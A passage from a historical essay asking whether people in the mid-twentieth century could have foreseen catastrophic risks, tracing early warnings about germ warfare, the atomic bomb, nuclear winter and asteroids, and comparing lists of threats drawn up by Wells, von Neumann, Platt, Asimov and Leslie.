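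London anticipated less than this summary suggests. In the full text, reprinted in *The Strength of the Strong*, the tubes hold smallpox, cholera, plague and other familiar diseases, which scientists have grown but not altered. A new and deadlier germ appears, apparently because some of the plagues have hybridised, but nobody planned it and it doesn't affect the plot. When disease reaches the besieging armies, it kills 60,000 soldiers before doctors stop it. One nation dies, and the rest of humanity flourishes. London did foresee government scientists preparing germ warfare in secret, and he ended the story with the nations pledging never to use such methods on one another again.

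Real diplomats made a similar pledge in 1925. The Geneva Protocol added a ban on "bacteriological warfare" to the older rules against poison gas, as The Spectator (1968) recounts, so the fear of germ weapons had entered international law by then. But the protocol banned only the use of these weapons, not their production.

The bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury's work shows how easy it was to work out the danger by reading published research. Early in 1942 he could find no sign that anyone in the United States was taking germ warfare seriously. With a biochemist and a medical student, he wrote a ninety-page analysis using only published sources and sent it to the National Research Council that June. Rosebury remarks in *Peace or Pestilence* (1949) that anyone able to follow the technical literature could have written the same report. The three kept it secret until the war was over. The government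 had in fact begun its own secret inquiries in 1941, and Rosebury went to work for the resulting weapons project, which employed nearly 3,900 people at its peak.

After the war he turned against it. In his book he warned that a war with germs and atomic bombs might set civilisation back by centuries, or even leave the world "to the rats and the cockroaches". He also quoted an official American report to the United Nations (UN), which said that research would probably produce germs far more virulent than any then known. So by 1949 readers of his book could learn that governments expected to make diseases worse. But he mentioned extinction only as a possible result of a world war fought with every weapon at once.

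Our altruist would also have found experts who disagreed. The subject had reached general readers by 1948, when Harper's Magazine published *If biological warfare comes*. But after a run of alarming stories, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, announced that people had grossly exaggerated the danger. Time's *No Germ Warfare?* reports that a bacteriologist at Johns Hopkins University called it "bunk". A US defence manual from December 1950 accepted that an enemy could use germs effectively, but said there was no basis in scientific fact for the idea of a new, super-virulent agent or of an epidemic that kept spreading. A sensible person who read all this in 1955 would have worried about germ attacks on cities, but probably not about the survival of the species.

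Hardly anyone was trying to control germ weapons in the 1940s. In 1946 the UN told its new Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic bombs and all other weapons of mass destruction. Rosebury complained that the commission considered only atomic energy, although a Polish delegate had planned to raise germ weapons in 1947. In July 1948 the UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie, pointed out that no member state had proposed any way to control germ weapons. Meselson, a biologist who later led the campaign against these weapons, could recall only Rosebury making a sustained effort against the American programme between 1944 and 1950 (Meselson 1986).

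### A threat to the whole species

Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for his work on bacterial genetics, did more than anyone else to connect germ weapons with human extinction. Lederberg (1966) warned in *A Treaty Proposal On Germ Warfare*, published in the Washington Post, that the large-scale use of infectious agents was a potential threat to the whole species, because viruses released in a war might mutate and cause a new Black Death. The deadly virus he feared would have arisen by chance rather than by design.

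Two years later he was worrying about designed pathogens as well. One of his columns from August 1968 is called *Swift Biological Advance Can Be Bent to Genocide*. In another that month, in The Washington Post (1968), he argued that modern medicine could probably contain a natural outbreak of plague, but that it was a delusion to expect it to contain a germ that people had deliberately improved. Around the same time, the bacteriologist Salvador Luria speculated that a "diabolical individual" might one day make a virus in a laboratory and hold the world to ransom with it. Time's *Toward the Doomsday Bug* reports this and adds that few specialists in germ warfare worried about such bizarre schemes.

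Lederberg gave his most complete warning in a speech on 18 November 1969, *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* (Lederberg 1969), which he presented to a committee of Congress two weeks later. He argued that only rich industrial countries could build nuclear weapons, so a few great powers had been able to keep them to themselves and deter one another, but germ weapons were cheap. The great powers had no use for germ weapons, because nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack, yet their research would teach small countries and insurgents how to make them. He expected any secret to leak within about ten years, and he compared the enterprise to selling hydrogen bombs at the supermarket.

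He was just as worried about accidents. He said that germs had escaped from weapons laboratories before and would again, and that nobody could be sure one of these laboratories wouldn't start a catastrophic worldwide epidemic. Staff in ordinary laboratories had been catching diseases from their work for decades, but this seems to be the first clear statement by a leading scientist that a laboratory accident could threaten everybody.

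In an August 1970 address to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, Lederberg described the designed disease in more detail. Chemists had just assembled a small gene. He predicted that they would be able to make small viruses within a decade and later engineer new ones "to exquisite detail". He warned that a military contest in this field might become a search for the most efficient way of removing people from the planet. The idea had already appeared in fiction. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), a future human species releases a germ that destroys its Martian enemies and nearly all of itself.

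Some of Lederberg's evidence was weak. His favourite precedent was the Black Death, which he blamed in 1969 on Tartars who threw infected corpses into a Genoese colony in the Crimea. He later admitted in Geneva that the plague would almost certainly have reached Europe anyway. But his main argument didn't depend on this precedent, and a newspaper reader could have followed that argument from 1966. MacAskill's original claim about synthetic biology is wrong for 1970 but has some merit for 1955.

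### The treaty

On 25 November 1969, a week after Lederberg's speech, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He said such weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations", which is close to a longtermist reason for giving them up.

That was unlikely to have been Nixon's main reason for giving up germ weapons. Matthew Meselson had argued since the early 1960s that they were no use to the United States, and he had influence with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former colleague at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) gives Meselson's case at the time. He called the weapons militarily inconvenient as well as socially disastrous, since commanders couldn't predict how far a disease would spread. The introduction to his interview in Statecraft's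 *How to ban biological weapons* mentions that Nixon was reading Michael Crichton, whose bestseller about a lethal microbe from space came out in 1969. If Nixon read that book, at least one person with the power to act had come across the subject in a novel. But his generals placed little value on the weapons he gave up, and he kept the nuclear ones.

Lederberg thought this was why governments had to hurry. In Geneva he argued that no country yet relied on germ weapons for its security, because nobody trusted them to work. He thought that once scientists made them reliable, the great powers would come to depend on them and it would be too late for a ban. An altruist who had saved her money until the weapons were better understood would have missed the easiest time to get rid of them.

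The Biological Weapons Convention came sooner than people expected. Britain had proposed banning germ weapons separately from poison gas, which was harder to deal with, but in 1968 few diplomats thought the plan had a realistic chance. The Soviet Union criticised it for two years, then changed its mind in March 1971, according to The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971). The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

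The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, make or keep germs of any origin for hostile purposes, so the ban already covered engineered diseases that nobody could yet make. Nearly every country has since joined, and no government now admits to having biological weapons.

But the treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. The treaty also did very little to guard against Luria's diabolical individual. Members had to pass laws binding their own citizens, but more than a decade later, Peace Magazine's *How to Prevent a Biological Arms Race* listed only seven that had done so.

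### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that ordinary research might accidentally create a harmful microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. One signer, Norton Zinder, had been Lederberg's student. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

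In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but not to do the most dangerous kinds. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 for research it funded. Some of the safety know-how came from the American germ warfare programme. In a 2021 dissertation on the scientists at Fort Detrick, the programme's research centre, Vogel describes the safety equipment they developed as one of its main legacies to civilian science.

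Surprisingly, Lederberg was among those at Asilomar who resisted strict rules. He feared that the rules would harden into law. His resistance was partly justified, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and within a few years officials were relaxing the precautions. Asilomar shows that scientists could foresee a possible danger and act on it within months, though it's weaker evidence that they could pick the right danger to act on.

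The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting had also agreed not to talk about the worse danger, biological weapons. Berg said in an interview late in life that they had focused on the science and "didn't discuss biological warfare" (quoted in Jacobsen (2026), *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). Jacobsen thinks they should have, and reports that David Baltimore, another of the organisers, came to agree. They had some reason not to, since the Biological Weapons Convention was about to take effect and a meeting that also tried to settle military policy might have settled nothing. But a treaty between governments couldn't settle which results were too dangerous for a biologist to publish, and nobody else tried to for nearly thirty years. Biological weapons were on the programme when scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary.

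### The Soviet programme

Meanwhile the Soviet Union, one of the three countries responsible for administering the convention, was breaking it on a large scale. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to apply the new genetics to weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. By most accounts, Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the field had military uses. They had read the same journals as Lederberg, and the possibilities that frightened him helped them get funding.

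The programme soon had the kind of accident he had warned about. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson himself thought this might well be true. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and Meselson then led the team that traced the deaths to the plant. The outbreak didn't spread further because anthrax doesn't normally pass from one person to another.

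The convention may have slowed the Soviet programme a little by forcing it into hiding. In recollections published by the Arms Control Association, former weapons scientists described orders they knew were technically impossible. Officials put secrecy first, so many facilities couldn't share practical know-how. But the Soviet military hid most things, so it might have kept the programme secret even without the convention.

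### Could arms control have done more?

Shulman thinks that a longtermist movement could have made biological arms control "much more effective" and produced better rules for research that can be used for harm as well as good.

Stronger proposals for controlling biological weapons existed early on. In his 1966 column, Lederberg called for a treaty banning all secret research on living organisms. Every doctor and life scientist would register with an international body, report on their work periodically and, ideally, have the right to travel abroad to report violations. In 1969 he also proposed sanctions agreed in advance and international laboratories to watch for dangerous organisms. Britain's first draft treaty would have let the UN secretary-general investigate claims that a country had used germ weapons, but the superpowers dropped this provision. So few people were working on the problem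 that Rosebury, Meselson and Lederberg each made a noticeable difference more or less alone. A dozen full-time staff with money for lawyers and conferences would have been a big addition. The Biological Weapons Convention got a permanent office only in 2006, with three employees.

The main reason to doubt that a treaty with inspections was possible is the Soviet Union. Its leaders refused foreign inspections of their military sites throughout these years, and a government prepared to build Biopreparat was very unlikely to sign a treaty that would expose it. In the 1940s, Rosebury had already blamed the failure of atomic control partly on the complete lack of trust between the two sides. Germ weapons are also unusually hard to inspect for. *US GE weapons offensive* (2001), a newspaper commentary reposted by GMWatch, pointed out that much of what governments did in the name of assessing threats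 looked just like preparation for an attack. That same year, a decade after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States rejected an inspection plan that negotiators had worked on for over six years.

Shulman is probably right about research rules and national laws, which didn't need Soviet consent. He is probably too optimistic about inspections, at least before 1990. But Lederberg's scheme for scientists to report violations looks better in hindsight than it must have in 1966. The West learned how big the Soviet programme was in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, contacted the British while in France on business and told them about it.

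## Nuclear weapons foreseen, nuclear winter missed

Lederberg warned of engineered diseases years before anyone could have made one. Physicists had even longer to anticipate the atomic bomb, since they argued for almost forty years about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms. They then took nearly forty more years to notice that smoke from burning cities might kill more people than the bombs themselves. An altruist in 1930 could have read about atomic war in a novel, but even in 1955 she could have learned of nuclear winter only by discovering it herself.

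### Forty years of argument

In 1903 the British chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" and might need only a suitable detonator. He had been working in Montreal with the physicist Ernest Rutherford on radioactive elements such as radium, whose atoms break down and give off energy. Soddy later lectured about this energy in Cambridge, London and Manchester, though he admitted that the breakup of one atom didn't set off another. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens consider him the first person to draw public attention to the danger (*Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

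H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on Soddy's work. In it, scientists learn to make ordinary elements radioactive in 1933, and in 1956 a world war fought with atomic bombs destroys the major cities. Wells got the first date right to within a few weeks, but his bombs go on exploding for days, unlike real ones. In April 1914, Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that the control over atoms Wells described did not look at all promising, because every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed.

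Scientists went on disagreeing for another twenty years. These are some of the opinions that Badash and colleagues collected:

| Year | Scientist | Could people ever release atomic energy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, Russian mineralogist | Certainly, though it might take a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, British biochemist | Yes, but only after people had travelled to the moon |
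| About 1930 | Robert Millikan, American physicist | No, because the creator had made nature foolproof |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence, American physicist | Perhaps, since it was a matter of marksmanship |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Trying was fruitless |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, Soviet physicist | Yes, if someone found a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, French physicist | Yes, probably through explosive chain reactions |
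| 1936 | Niels Bohr, Danish physicist | The more physicists learned, the remoter it seemed |

The most famous remark came in September 1933, when Rutherford told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy with existing means and knowledge was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds. His colleagues could split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. Since each proton carried a million electronvolts, the process used several million times more energy than it released.

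Some of Rutherford's other reasons were worse. He once assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. It had happened. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years earlier. Rutherford was also less sure than he sounded. Around 1930 he privately told a senior British defence official that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

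A lone altruist could easily have read about the atomic bomb in a famous story, but whether a specialist would have confirmed the danger depends on whom she asked. In 1935 Joliot-Curie would probably have told her to take the idea seriously, and Einstein would have told her not to bother.

### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after Hitler took power, was living in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and because neutrons carry no electric charge, an atomic nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would keep reacting by itself.

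Such a reaction grows very fast. One neutron becomes two, then four, and after 80 doublings there are about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes less than a millionth of a second.

Szilard had read Wells's novel in 1932 without wondering whether such things could happen. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty, and the Admiralty sealed it in 1936. He says he wanted the patent kept secret because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. This is a good example of how fiction can aid foresight. The novel didn't persuade him that atomic bombs were possible, but it helped him understand the consequences once he had a mechanism.

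Szilard persuaded few other people. His first candidate, beryllium, turned out to be stable, and he had suspected it only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. His patent also relied partly on heavy relatives of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. An altruist who consulted Blackett would have heard that Szilard was getting carried away, which was a reasonable opinion on the evidence of 1934.

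Szilard wanted money to hire someone to test each of the 92 known elements, but he didn't get it. That same year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split it without realising it. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in print that the uranium might have broken into large pieces, but physicists ignored her. By December 1938 Szilard had given up and written to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons were turning uranium into barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting in two, and Frisch named the process fission.

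### Did his foresight reduce the danger?

Szilard, who had moved to New York, immediately wanted to keep the research from Germany. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a chain reaction and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means they might die of it. Rabi had agreed with Rutherford in 1933, but here he was using expected-value reasoning.

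Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard had been planning for this moment since 1935, when he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. In the spring of 1939 he and his friends nearly succeeded. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his papers, and Blackett expected the leading British journals to cooperate. Even Bohr agreed to the plan, though he doubted that a bomb was practical or that anyone could keep the secret.

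Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. They thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and were more interested in nuclear power. They also believed, because of a mistaken press release, that an American laboratory had already announced their main result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split uranium atom releases between three and four neutrons. The paper prompted German scientists to write to their government about nuclear energy. It also prompted George Thomson to warn the British government, though he had shown no enthusiasm when Szilard told him about chain reactions a few years earlier.

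Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Columbia to withhold Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists mismeasured the absorption, gave up on carbon and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water instead. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. By that summer a committee of physicists was checking American papers on fission before publication, without government help.

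Katja Grace studied these efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether they held lessons for people worried about AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her view that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. She is also less sure than Szilard was about why he took out the patent, and thinks he may have wanted the military to notice it.

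The other half of Szilard's strategy was to make sure Germany didn't get the bomb first. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace finds that it led to a government committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. The committee barely did anything. When Szilard asked it about secrecy in April 1940, he was told only that the scientists might censor themselves. Most historians give more credit to British scientists, who calculated in 1940 and 1941 that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry.

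Szilard did hasten the bomb in a more direct way. The Nuclear Museum credits him with much of the design of the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, and with helping to discover that boron was contaminating its graphite. Larger reactors later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Others would probably have solved these problems, but perhaps not as quickly.

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project, was trying to prevent the bomb's use. That month he and six colleagues in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and set off an arms race, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome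 America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The forecast was impressive, but it did not change the government's plans. A panel of scientists that included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly.

Szilard kept asking himself how much blame he deserved. *Leo Szilard, war criminal?* (Wellerstein, 2014) discusses his 1949 story "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which the Soviet Union defeats the United States with a virus and puts Szilard on trial for his part in the bomb.

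The overall effect is hard to judge. One commenter in the 2019 exchange praised Szilard for a large and effective strategy to get the bomb to the democracies before the dictatorships. The strategy was sensible in 1939, when nobody could have known how badly the German project would go. But Germany turned out not to be close to a bomb, so Szilard's main effect may have been to bring the American bomb forward slightly.

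Szilard's failure to raise money in 1934 probably mattered more than any of his successes. If an altruist who had read Wells had paid for his survey of the elements, Szilard would have reached uranium eventually, and the world might have learned about fission several years before the war. According to Physics World, he was later glad he hadn't started the search in Britain, because Germany might then have got the bomb first. An altruist who had correctly identified the danger and the best person to work on it could easily have made things worse.

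### How people missed nuclear winter

By the early 1940s the idea of an atomic bomb was a staple of science journalism and science fiction, according to *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014). But for decades almost everyone who studied nuclear war overlooked nuclear winter, one of its worst effects.

If enough smoke from burning cities rises above the rain that would wash it out, it can spread around the world and absorb sunlight, causing a nuclear winter. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first calculation of how much light the smoke might block. The next year Richard Turco, who coined the term "nuclear winter", estimated the effect on temperature with four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. They found that large regions might stay below freezing for months, even in summer, according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

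Most of the ingredients had been available for a long time:

- *Volcanoes can cool the planet.* Benjamin Franklin suggested this in 1784, and by the early twentieth century scientists had linked several cold years to eruptions.
- *Bombs can set whole cities on fire.* Allied bombers started firestorms in Hamburg in 1943 and Dresden in 1945, and the atomic bomb started one in Hiroshima.
- *Smoke can block the sun far from the fire.* In September 1950 smoke from forest fires in western Canada made it so dark in parts of the eastern United States that streetlights came on in the afternoon.
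- *A nuclear war might change the weather.* A science fiction story of 1947 described a terrible winter caused by dust from atomic bombs. By 1956 the US Weather Bureau thought it conceivable that the dust from a nuclear war could start an ice age.

Apart from the Canadian fires, the last two examples come from *Wintry Doom* (2022), the American Institute of Physics' history of the idea. The Weather Bureau didn't publicise its study. A leading climatologist did warn in a published review in 1958 that dust from such a war might affect the climate for several years, but hardly anyone noticed.

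Later studies came close to foreseeing nuclear winter but focused on other effects. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* describes how military planners chose to judge weapons by their blast, which was certain to happen, and treated fire as secondary. Studies in 1965 and 1966 considered the environment and the weather but lacked the data to make a convincing case. *Nuclear Winter Theory*, another history, adds that the 1966 study was classified, so scientists couldn't discuss it in public. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that dust from a 10,000-megaton war would probably cool the planet no more than the 1883 eruption of Krakatau had, and it was much more worried about the ozone layer.

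The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich did speculate about smoke in 1970. In 1977 Paul Ehrlich and two co-authors criticised the Academy's panel, suggesting that firestorms might pollute the air badly enough to drive humanity extinct. So by the 1970s a very wide search could have found the idea in print, though not a calculation to support it.

Scientists finally did the calculation because of work on other subjects. Crutzen had been measuring smoke from forest clearance in Brazil, James Pollack and Brian Toon had been trying to explain why a dust storm had cooled the atmosphere of Mars, and Turco had been modelling the dust from an asteroid impact. The National Academies call this work "a series of unplanned, separate scientific developments".

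### Would a search in the 1950s have found it?

The Weather Bureau was one step away in 1956. Its scientists knew that a nuclear war could put dust into the upper atmosphere and that dust could cool the planet, and they only had to ask the same question about smoke. If a longtermist movement had existed and had worked heavily on nuclear weapons, as one commenter in 2019 expected, it could have hired a meteorologist and a fire expert and asked them how a nuclear war might kill people in countries that nobody had bombed. It is hard to believe that such a group would have worked for several years without mentioning smoke. (It is also easy to believe this once we know the answer.)

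Estimating the effect would have been harder than thinking of it. The formula was two centuries old, but the result depends heavily on the amount of smoke. If there are *m* grams of smoke above each square metre of ground, and each gram blocks *k* square metres of light, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−*km*). If *k* is 3, a gram of smoke above every square metre of the northern hemisphere, about 250 million tonnes in total, would let through only 5% of the light. With a tenth as much smoke, 74% would get through, and with a hundredth, 97%.

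Anyone with a slide rule could have done this calculation in 1955, but nobody knew which of the three amounts was right. Finding out required knowing how much in a city would burn, how black the smoke would be, how high it would rise and how long it would stay there. Scientists still disagreed about this in the 1980s. More detailed models soon suggested a ruinous "nuclear fall" instead of a winter. According to the American Institute of Physics, much better models in this century again predicted that a full-scale war would cause years of frozen summers and might kill half of humanity.

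A search in the 1950s would therefore probably have produced a good question and a very uncertain answer. That would still have been useful, because measuring smoke from fires is cheap compared with almost any other work on nuclear weapons. Governments might then have been warned in the 1960s rather than in 1983, while they were still building up their arsenals.

MacAskill uses nuclear winter as an example of what people in 1970 didn't know, and he is right that they hadn't calculated it. But this gap mattered less than it might seem. Popular novels and films of the 1950s showed radioactive dust killing everyone on Earth. Experts dismissed this as impossible, but an altruist who believed the films would have tried to prevent nuclear war, which is also what nuclear winter gives us reason to do. She would more likely have been wrong about details, such as whether people in neutral countries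 would be safe.

### Looking up and working out

People can learn of a danger by reading a description of it or, if nobody has described it yet, by working it out from facts recorded for other purposes. By 1914 anyone could read about the idea of an atomic bomb, but Szilard had to work out the chain reaction. In 1955 someone would have had to work out nuclear winter from such facts, but by 1977 a very diligent reader could have found a description of it.

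Reading more helps a great deal with looking things up, because one good source is enough. Working something out requires finding all the necessary facts and then seeing how they fit together. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of finding each of three necessary facts, and a 10% chance of making the connection once she knows all three. Her chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 5%. Reading everything ever published would raise it only to 10%.

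Dividing up the reading makes a movement much better than a lone altruist at finding dangers in print, but it can be a disadvantage when seeing the danger requires combining facts from different fields. If one member reads about volcanoes, another about firestorms and a third about bombs, nobody has all the facts unless they talk to each other. Szilard knew all the relevant facts himself and had a strong interest in the answer, and he thought of the chain reaction within two years of the discovery of the neutron. The facts behind nuclear winter were spread among people who mostly didn't know each other, and connecting them took about thirty years.

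Asteroid impact is a similar case, except that one important piece of evidence was missing. In 1956 the biologist M. W. de Laubenfels suggested in a scientific journal that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, but he had no direct evidence and few people took notice. In 1980 Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues found such evidence in a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained an unusually large amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They argued that an asteroid had thrown up enough dust to block the sun and starve most living things.

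Some of the other evidence was already in storage. In the early 1950s, Mexico's state oil company had drilled into the buried crater in Yucatán and mistaken the melted rock for volcanic lava. Scientists identified the crater only in 1991.

In 1967, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned, as a class exercise, how to deflect an asteroid with nuclear bombs on Saturn V rockets. This was thirteen years before scientists reported evidence that an asteroid had caused a mass extinction. But if MacAskill's figure of one in a hundred million a year is roughly right, the delay in learning about the danger did very little harm.

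The asteroid theory turned out to matter more for understanding nuclear war. In March 1981 William Moran of the National Research Council noticed that a nuclear war might throw up dust much as the asteroid had, and the meetings he started brought Turco's work on dust together with Crutzen's on smoke. A donor in 1975 who wanted to know more about nuclear war could have funded a study of smoke if she had thought of it, but she would never have thought to fund the measurements of iridium in Italian clay that led to the asteroid theory.

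## Picking the right danger out of many

An altruist who searched widely in the 1960s could have listed several dozen threats to humanity. The list might well have included thinking machines and engineered germs, along with famines, comets and dictators. She would then have had to decide which to work on.

MacAskill conceded that people in the 1950s could have found the danger from AI. He then questioned whether, if he had been alive at the time, he would have settled on AI or on something that turned out to matter less.

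### The case of nanotechnology

His example of a group that may have chosen badly is the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in California in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, which describes molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one escaped and kept copying itself, it and its copies might consume every living thing on Earth.

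Nobody has built such a machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, and in 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper explaining that molecular factories wouldn't need parts able to copy themselves in the wild. But for a long time, some people still considered nanotechnology about as dangerous as AI. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median guess was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the same chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would. Ord's 2020 table of existential risks had no separate entry for nanotechnology.

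This supports MacAskill. If people at a conference on this subject couldn't separate the two in 2008, a lone altruist in 1955 had little hope of picking AI except by luck.

But choosing nanotechnology was a less serious mistake than it sounds. Drexler also devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to thinking machines and treated them as a danger. He later moved to Oxford and worked on AI safety. Someone who joined the Foresight Institute in 1988 would have spent years on the wrong problem, but would also have met many of the people who later worked on AI safety.

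### Lists that people really made

The 2019 commenter guessed that an earlier generation's movement would have spread its effort more evenly, with nuclear weapons and permanent dictatorship high on its agenda. The commenter also thought it might have studied nuclear winter and radioactive "dirty bombs" sooner, and helped the world react faster when scientists recognised the risk from asteroids. Shulman believes such a movement would have found AI and engineered plagues. We can check both views against lists that real people drew up.

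Wells, in *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in 1902, complained that no first-class mind had yet applied itself to forecasting. He thought it could become a science. Nobody can say where one grain of sand will land when a cart tips out its load, but anyone can predict the shape of the heap, and he expected large numbers of people to be predictable in the same way. Near the end he listed things that might finish off the human race:

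- a large body from space that collides with the Earth
- a disease that kills everybody
- poison in the air, from a comet's tail or from inside the Earth
- new animals that prey on people
- a drug, or a madness that wrecks people's minds
- the cooling of the sun

Wells found the last of these the most convincing, although by the physics of his day it was millions of years off. His list of ways humanity might end came almost entirely from nature and included no weapons or machines, even though he had a better imagination for technology than almost anyone alive and would be writing about atomic bombs within twelve years. He then told his audience that he didn't believe in any of these endings, because he had faith that the world had a purpose.

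John von Neumann's essay "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in June 1955, comes closest to a direct test of the 1950s question. He was worried about nuclear war, but the new danger that interested him most was control of the climate. He thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world slightly, and he expected governments to learn how to change the weather on purpose and perhaps to fight wars with it. He also wrote about automation but did not warn that machines might outthink people, even though he may have needed less searching than anyone else in 1955 to see that danger.

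*What We Must Do*, a 1969 essay in *Science* by the biophysicist John Platt, ranked the world's problems by how soon they would become crises, how many people they would affect and how badly. "Total annihilation" by nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological war came first by a wide margin. Famine, ecological damage and the gap between rich and poor countries were one grade lower, and strong dictatorships were below those. Platt wanted to mobilise scientists as governments had done in wartime for antisubmarine research and the atomic bomb. He complained that nobody had a system for generating ideas or for paying teams to turn them into solutions.

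Platt's parallel list for the United States included computers twice, as a threat to privacy and, under automation, as a cause of unemployment. He classed the worry about unemployment among "exaggerated dangers and hopes", along with frozen bodies and sperm banks. His list for the whole world has a similar class, which includes the melting of the ice caps. He was right to put weapons first, but a donor who followed his list would have ignored global warming.

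Isaac Asimov, who had invented fictional laws to keep robots obedient, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. He sorted disasters into five classes, from those that would make the whole universe uninhabitable to those that would destroy only civilisation. Most of the book is about natural disasters. He left until the end the dangers he thought people should deal with first, mainly war, overpopulation and running out of resources. He asked whether computers might replace us, but he was more hopeful about a partnership than afraid of a takeover. He missed the effect on the climate of smoke from burning cities, as nearly everyone did before 1982.

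The first of these lists that looks modern is in *The End of the World* (1996), by the philosopher John Leslie. He includes nuclear and germ warfare, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, asteroids, physics experiments that go wrong, and some philosophical views that he thought might lead people to stop caring whether humanity survived. He put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30%, but he didn't clearly rank the dangers. The list doesn't include permanent dictatorship, since his subject was extinction.

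Nuclear war is on every list after 1945, usually at the top, which fits the commenter's guess. There is less evidence for a strong focus on totalitarianism, since only Platt listed dictatorship and he didn't rank it very high. The lists support Shulman's view on germ weapons from 1969 onwards, but they support it less on AI, which two careful and well-informed people left out in 1955 and 1969. His movement might still have found that danger, because it would have had many members and years to ask around. But the lists make this look likely rather than nearly certain, and none of them puts AI first.

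### What happened when organisations chose

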